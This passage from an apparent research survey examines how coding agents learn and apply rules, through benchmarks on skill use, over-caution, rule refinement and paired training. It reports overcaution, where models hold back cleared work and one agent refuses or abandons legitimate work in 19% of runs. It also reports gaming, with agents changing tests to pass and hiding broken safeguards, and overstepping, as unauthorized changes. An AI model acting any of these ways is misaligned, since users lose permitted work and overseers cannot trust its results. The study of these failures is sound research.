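Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, plan to measure how instructions change coding agents' use of skills, but they have so far published only the study's design. Agents will receive one of four levels of pressure: no instruction, advice to use skills where relevant, an order to use the available skills, or an order to use one particular skill by name. The researchers will test each level with the relevant skill present and with only three irrelevant skills present. They will use a skill description that agents have previously acted on about half the time, so that the rate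 can either rise or fall.

If the agent opens skills more often whether or not the relevant skill is present, that would suggest it has become more willing to open them, whereas an increase only when the relevant skill is present would suggest that the instruction helps it choose. The instruction to use the available skills is hard to interpret because an agent that then opens an irrelevant skill may simply be obeying. Even the strictest version names a skill that is missing in half of the tests, so an agent that opens another one instead has made a different kind of mistake.

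The irrelevant skills cover other kinds of programming work, such as testing or security. They resemble the task less than near misses usually do, so the study could underestimate the problem. The study is also likely to miss moderate effects. With ten trials per condition, only differences of at least 40 percentage points are statistically significant, and a single comparison has an 18% chance of detecting a difference of 25 points.

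Another part of the plan, closer to the variance note, checks whether an agent that has a skill for running tests or updating documentation does so after a programming task that didn't ask for it. It measures whether the agent performs the action, not whether it opens the skill file.

### Holding back work that is cleared

Too much caution also causes problems. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) asked models whether a proposed action at work could go ahead or had to wait for a person. They ran 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting five times on each of 106 written scenarios and used the majority answer. The evidence is indirect because the models only judged actions and had no extracted rules.

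Many scenarios come from real incidents. In one, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a calculation that a legal review has found unlawful. Every model held the notices back. In the matching scenario, the agent has a single notice to send, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's records and a fair process. Twenty-four of the 30 combinations held this notice back too, although it should have been sent.

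Overall, the models held back 28.1% of the work they should have allowed and allowed 1.0% of the work they should have held back. There were 56 scenarios of the first kind and 50 of the second, so the imbalance doesn't come from unequal numbers. (The exact counts are 471 of 1,677 and 15 of 1,500. Three answers are missing from the first total because the models gave no readable decision.)

Serdar and Mertayak also give two other pairs of figures, which come from the same answers:

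| Calculation | Cleared work held back | Unsafe work allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios, original labels | 28.1% | 1.0% |
| Without 17 scenarios that had an automatic risk flag | 19.4% | 1.25% |
| All scenarios, labels from a majority of three raters | 41.1% | 0.36% |

In the 17 scenarios, the test software had added a warning based on keyword matches. In two of them, it matched words like "score" in the names of audit tools. Excluding these scenarios removes a misleading cue that probably made the models more cautious. The last row uses different labels because the raters' majority agreed with the original label on only 87.7% of scenarios. Under all three calculations, models wrongly held back much more than they wrongly let through, but the share of cleared work they held back ranges from a fifth to two-fifths.

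The claim that resemblance to a famous incident misleads models has weaker support. With the original labels, models were right on 98.5% of the scenarios based on incidents and 63.8% of the matching scenarios with the evidence reversed. Using the raters' labels instead shrinks this gap from about 35 points to 4.

The prompt may also have caused some of the caution. It told the models to ask a person when an action was materially risky, and listed external, sensitive and costly actions among the examples. A debt notice is arguably all three, even when every check has been signed. A model that held it back may have followed the prompt and given too little weight to the evidence. With only one prompt, the results can't show how much a different one would help.

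The models in *SteerBench-Work* seem to have the opposite problem from those in *AgentAbstain*, even though some models were in both tests. GPT-5.5 leaned toward acting in *AgentAbstain*, with a c of 0.47. In *SteerBench-Work*, without reasoning, it held back 30% of cleared work and allowed one unsafe action out of 50, which gives a c of about −0.8. The scenarios differ in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. One likely reason is that in *SteerBench-Work* the model judges a single action and is told which risks to consider, whereas in *AgentAbstain* it has a task to finish and has to notice the problem itself.

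## Teaching the boundary with counterexamples and paired cases

An unwanted variance note can help correct the rule behind it if someone marks the note as a mistake. Beno's results suggest that such counterexamples already help when a developer pastes them into the prompt. A developer can also use them to rewrite the stored rule or to train the model on pairs of similar jobs that need different treatment.

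### One round of refinement

Suppose the stored rule is "add a variance note to every reconciliation". The agent has applied it to ten reconciliations, and the user kept five of the notes and deleted the other five. The developer runs the rule on all ten jobs and finds five false positives. The developer then looks for a condition that holds where the user kept the note and fails where the user deleted it. After adding this condition to the rule, the developer runs the new rule on all ten jobs, including the five that the old rule got right.

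These invented results compare four conditions that the developer might try:

| Condition added to the rule | Wanted notes added | Unwanted notes added | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.67 |
| The accounts are in euros | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.71 |
| The request contains the word "threshold" | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 |
| The head of finance sent the request | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.89 |
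| The request sets an amount above which gaps need explaining | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 |

Two of the conditions remove every unwanted note, but the one about the head of finance also removes a note the user wanted, which only the recheck shows. Matching on the word "threshold" would produce both false positives and false negatives, because one request mentions last year's threshold and another sets a threshold without using the word.

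If the head of finance had sent all five jobs that needed a note, that condition would have scored 1.00 too, and it would have been impossible to tell from these ten jobs which condition was right. Such coincidences are common in small samples. If there are 20 irrelevant conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding in any given job, an average of 20/2⁴ = 1.25 will match the labels on four jobs perfectly by chance. With ten labeled jobs, the average is only 20/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

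More jobs don't help, however, if the irrelevant condition always accompanies the real one, for example if this company sets thresholds only at the end of a quarter. The developer can find out which condition matters with a matched pair, by removing the threshold from a quarter-end job and asking the user whether the note still belongs.

### Finding the missing condition by program

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates this loop for rules that flag dangerous actions. Each rule combines yes-or-no tests from a fixed list, such as whether a command deletes files or a file is temporary. Experts wrote the original rules, and people labeled each recorded session as safe or unsafe. A false positive is a safe session that the rules flag.

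In every round, AutoSpec collects the rules' false positives and false negatives and passes them to a logic solver. This software searches for the smallest combination of tests that holds for every missed unsafe session and for none of the wrongly flagged safe ones. AutoSpec then uses those tests to make candidate edits of four kinds, where φ is the rule's current condition and p is a test:

- add a condition: φ becomes φ ∧ p
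- add an exception: φ becomes φ ∧ ¬p
- drop a condition that is already in φ
- add a separate rule for cases that φ misses

A rule against deleting files, for example, can get an exception for temporary files. AutoSpec tests each candidate rule on all the labeled sessions and keeps the one with the highest F1, using precision to break ties. It stops when no candidate improves F1, when F1 reaches a target, or after a set number of rounds.

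No language model refines or applies these rules, so the evidence is indirect. It can show that labeled mistakes contain enough information to repair a rule, but not that a language model would make the same repair.

The table shows the results for agents that run code and for simulated household robots. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which Ma and colleagues refined the rules on 70% of the sessions and tested them on the other 30%.

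| Agents | Original rules: precision | Original rules: recall | Refined rules: precision | Refined rules: recall | New sessions: precision | New sessions: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 54% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Household robots | 100% | 33% | 92% | 94% | 80% | 89% |

The new sessions are the better guide. The paper describes the earlier columns as held-out results too, but their robot figures cover all 52 unsafe sessions in the data, and their F1 scores for the refined rules are identical to those on the sessions used for refinement. Ma and colleagues don't give the original rules' scores on the new sessions, so the size of the improvement there is unknown.

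The loop narrowed the coding rules, which were originally too broad, and broadened the robot rules, which were too narrow. Broadening the robot rules also led to false alarms, which made up a fifth of their alarms on the new sessions. If there were 30 of these sessions, as the split implies, the published figures fit either 4 false alarms among 12 safe sessions (a false positive rate of about 33%) or 2 among 21 (about 10%).

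The coding test may have been too easy. A language model generated the safe sessions from prompts that asked for versions of the unsafe operations that were harmless and wouldn't trigger the security tests. With real near misses, the available tests may not be able to distinguish them from unsafe operations.

Refinement can also make rules too narrow. When Ma and colleagues replaced the solver with simple statistics about how many cases each test covers, the resulting coding rules flagged no safe sessions but caught only 12 of 38 unsafe ones, while the original rules had caught 37. F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.48. These rules had the same problem as the condition about the head of finance, which removes every unwanted note but also some wanted ones. On the refinement data, F1 also fell from 0.98 to 0.72 when AutoSpec could make only one edit at a time, because an edit that removes a false positive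 may also lower recall, and restoring it may take a second edit.

The solver can choose only from the 16 to 24 tests on its list. If none of them checked for a threshold, it couldn't repair the variance-note rule, however many deleted notes it had. Ma and colleagues suggest treating errors that remain at the end as a sign that the list needs another test. A language model could write the missing condition in its own words, but it could also write one that the record doesn't support, as happened in *Phantom Guardrails*.

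### Rules with an "unless" field

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) include a field for exceptions in each of their rules for coding agents. The other four fields state when the rule applies, what not to do, what to do instead, and at which stage of the work to apply the rule. A rule for the variance note might read: "When the job is a reconciliation, do not add a variance note unless the request sets a threshold. Instead, deliver the reconciliation without one. Apply this before finishing the document."

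One of their examples covers the situation where the agents in *The Memory Trap* hid broken safeguards. When a test exposes a fault in code the agent has been asked to fix, the agent should fix the code and run the test again. It must not change the test to make it pass unless the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.

When merging rules, the procedure lets a general rule replace a specific one only if it keeps the specific rule's exceptions and doesn't restrict any additional legitimate work. This addresses a problem Zhang, Lin and colleagues observed, in which models dropped conditions from their lessons as they repeatedly rewrote them.

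Dai and Wang derived 15 of these rules from 461 failure records, then tested Claude Code, running the small model Haiku 4.5, on 100 other tasks, three times each. This evidence is partly direct, because the rules came from agents' records but the tested agent received them already written.

| Share of runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Some abnormal action, such as an unauthorized change | 69% | 27% |
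| All remaining legitimate work completed | 49% | 42% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19% |
| Everything handled correctly | 22% | 35% |

The rules helped overall, but the agent also gave up legitimate work in nearly a fifth of its runs. (The drop from 49% to 42% on its own could be due to chance.) The agent may have given up this work partly because each record documents a bad action, and the procedure fills in the "unless" field from what the task permitted. The last step of the refinement loop is to check whether a new rule would have blocked something useful, and the procedure can't do that without records of successful work.

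Some of the lost work came from rules that fired in the right place. Reviewers found 55 runs in which the rules kept the agent from doing some legitimate work, and in 29 of these the rules also prevented a bad action. In those 29 runs, the agent may have stopped the right step and then abandoned the rest of the job, which a better "unless" field wouldn't fix.

The test can't show how the rules would affect ordinary work, because every task contained a problem that someone had planted to provoke bad behavior. The reviewers could also see which runs had used the rules, and this might have influenced their judgments.

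### Linking procedures with opposite goals

An agent can confuse two stored procedures, even when both are correct, because each looks relevant to the other's task. For example, instructions for heating tin until it melts share most of their words with a request to cool tin until it solidifies.

*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks such pairs with contrast links. When the software retrieves one procedure, it also retrieves its opposite, along with a warning not to confuse them. The agent therefore sees something like Winston's arch next to a near miss when it has to choose. The evidence is direct in that the model wrote the procedures from its own runs, but the researchers supplied the list of opposites: heating and cooling, and creating and deleting.

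The average score on ScienceWorld, the text simulation of science experiments, was 78.7 without contrast links. It rose to 89.8 when the researchers placed the links by hand and to 96.7 when a program linked every pair that matched the list. On the household game ALFWorld, the corresponding scores were 89.5, 95.4 and 98.6. On web tasks with few opposites, the program's links raised the score by only 1.8 points. This pattern supports the explanation that the links prevent mix-ups between opposite tasks.

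The 18-point gain on ScienceWorld is uncertain because the test has only 23 tasks and a bad mistake can produce a negative score. If an agent goes from −100 to 100 on one task, its average rises by 200/23, or nearly 9 points, so two such changes would explain almost the whole gain. Without the links, the system scored 78.7, slightly below the 80.6 scored by an agent with no memory.

The worst failure in the study came from a different system, Hermes, an agent framework that also keeps a memory. It scored −100 on tasks about finding a living thing, and −80 with a stronger model, while an agent without memory solved these tasks. Zhu, Li and colleagues explain that Hermes retrieved a concrete procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and copied it. They didn't add contrast links to Hermes, and finding a living thing isn't on their list of opposites, so the experiment doesn't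 show that the links would have prevented this failure.

The links would also miss the bookkeeping case, because the March and April tasks are both called reconciliations and nothing in that name marks them as opposites. A developer would have to link them by condition, noting that one has a threshold and the other doesn't, after a person or program had noticed that difference.

### Training on matched pairs

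Editing one rule does not improve the next, but training a model on many matched pairs might teach it to check conditions in general. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tried this in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* with a 4-billion-parameter model that chooses an action from a list instead of writing text. The evidence is indirect because the model is given the rule in its input.

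In one pair of cases, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past its deadline, in which case the model should deny the request. One request is within the deadline and the other is past it. Everything else is the same, including the list of possible actions.

The model converts the situation and each action into separate lists of numbers and compares them, much as a memory system searches for rules. This is fast, but it handles conditions badly. Before the paired training, out of 17 options, the model picked the action the rule required only 24% of the time. A slower version that read the situation and the action together was always right.

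After training on pairs, the fast model got both sides right in 98.7% of 150 new pairs, up from 30% before. Additional training on unrelated data left it at 29%. The starting figure is what guessing would produce, since the model was right on 55% of individual cases and would get about 30% of pairs right (0.55²) if its errors were independent. Training on pairs also raised accuracy from 42% to 73% on rules that combined an exception with a numerical limit.

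The gain didn't clearly carry over to rules people had written for insurance, company policies and contracts. On 36 short questions, accuracy was 50% before and after the training. On 29 harder ones, it rose from 41% to 48%, a difference of two questions. The slower model, without paired training, scored 86% on the short questions and 66% on the harder ones.

Rajput and colleagues warn that even the 98.7% doesn't prove that the model uses the rule. All their pairs change the facts and keep the rule the same, so a model could learn that "past the deadline" goes with "deny" and never read the policy. A control that keeps the facts the same and changes the rule, for instance to a policy of releasing late payments, would settle this. They haven't run that control yet, nor a version with the rule deleted.

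The same control would be useful for the variance note. A developer could give the agent the April job with the reverse rule, "add a note only when there is no threshold". An agent that follows the stated rule would now add the note, but one that has only learned to omit notes from such jobs would still leave it out.

### A specific rule or general caution

Training with counterexamples could also make a model more reluctant to act in general. Abouzahra (2026) tested for this in *Learning When to Withdraw*, using a simulation where an agent has prepared actions such as purchase orders. Each action depends on certain evidence and permissions. When one of these fails, the agent should withdraw only the actions that depend on it. The prompt states all the rules, with examples, so the study again provides indirect evidence.

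Under one rule, an action should stay if it has another source of support. Abouzahra trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 scenarios that contained no such case. On new scenarios, the model wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had support. He then trained three more versions on an enriched set that included such cases, and each wrongly withdrew at most one of the 34. In the same group of tests, they also made 66% to 86% of the required withdrawals, up from 47% for the first model, so they hadn't just become reluctant to withdraw anything.

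Untrained models made no wrong withdrawals on the 34 cases either, but they made at most 6% of the required ones.

The enriched training was much less successful with a rule about delegated permissions. The enriched scenarios included both permissions that end when the person who granted them loses authority and independent permissions that continue. In the table, J counts every failure to keep an action as a wrong withdrawal. This is approximate because the model could also make other mistakes, such as asking for permission.

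| Training | Withdrawn when required | Kept when required | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 of 55 | 12 of 18 | −0.10 |
| Enriched, rules only in the prompt | 26 of 55 | 9 of 18 | −0.03 |
| Enriched, with a checklist | 41 of 55 | 6 of 18 | 0.08 |
| Enriched, with the same checklist under a name | 36 of 55 | 9 of 18 | 0.15 |

Enriched training mostly made the models more likely to withdraw. They made more correct withdrawals, but they also gave up more actions they should have kept. J stayed close to zero throughout, and with only 18 cases on one side of the comparison, even a value of 0.15 could be chance. On more complex scenarios with two levels of delegation, J was between −0.07 and 0.09.

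So the same training taught one distinction well and the other hardly at all. This may be because the scenario lists alternative support in a separate field, while the two kinds of permission differ only in a label. Abouzahra's experiment can't confirm this, because the enriched scenarios also differed from the originals in several other ways and he trained each version only once.

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tendency toward general caution. A history of refused actions made agents propose fewer forbidden actions of kinds they hadn't seen before, but the controls suggest that the agents had learned to avoid the refused effects broadly, not to apply one specific rule.

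### Near misses that nobody labeled

Training a model on some boundaries can make it worse at others. Another of Abouzahra's rules forbids carrying out certain actions together and requires the agent to reduce the last one to a safe partial version. Neither set of training scenarios contained this situation. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model handled 5 of 19 such cases correctly in one test and 15 of 21 in another. After the original training it handled none correctly, and the versions trained on the enriched set handled 0 to 3 in the first test and 0 to 6 in the second, even though the prompt still stated the rule. Abouzahra ran the untrained model in a more compressed format, which might account for some of the difference, but compression would be expected to lower that model's scores. A developer who tested only the rules covered in training would have missed this decline.

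Negative labels are also hard to collect. A user who deletes a variance note provides one, but a user who ignores an unwanted note seems to approve of it. If the user in the earlier example had overlooked the unwanted note on the job that mentions last year's threshold, the condition about the word "threshold" would have tied with the correct one, at an F1 of 0.91 each. A solver that requires a condition to separate the labels perfectly would have rejected both.

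Missing notes are probably harder to notice than unwanted ones. If users report mainly unwanted notes, the developer will get many reasons to narrow the rule in each round of refinement and few to widen it again. Recall could then fall without the reports showing it. To prevent this, the developer can rerun a fixed set of positive cases after every edit.

Rare near misses may not appear in the record. If one kind makes up 1% of jobs, the chance that 100 jobs include none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 jobs, it is about 5%. Refinement can't add an exception for a case missing from the record unless someone thinks of it and writes a test for it.

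An agent can partly make up for this by checking a rule against the run it came from before using it. Before adding the April note, it could look up the March job and compare the two requests. This doesn't require anyone to have foreseen a reconciliation without a threshold. Looking up the original runs helped in Lee and colleagues' tests. But the agent still has to recognize that the missing threshold matters, and some agents in *The Memory Trap* acted unsafely even with full transcripts.
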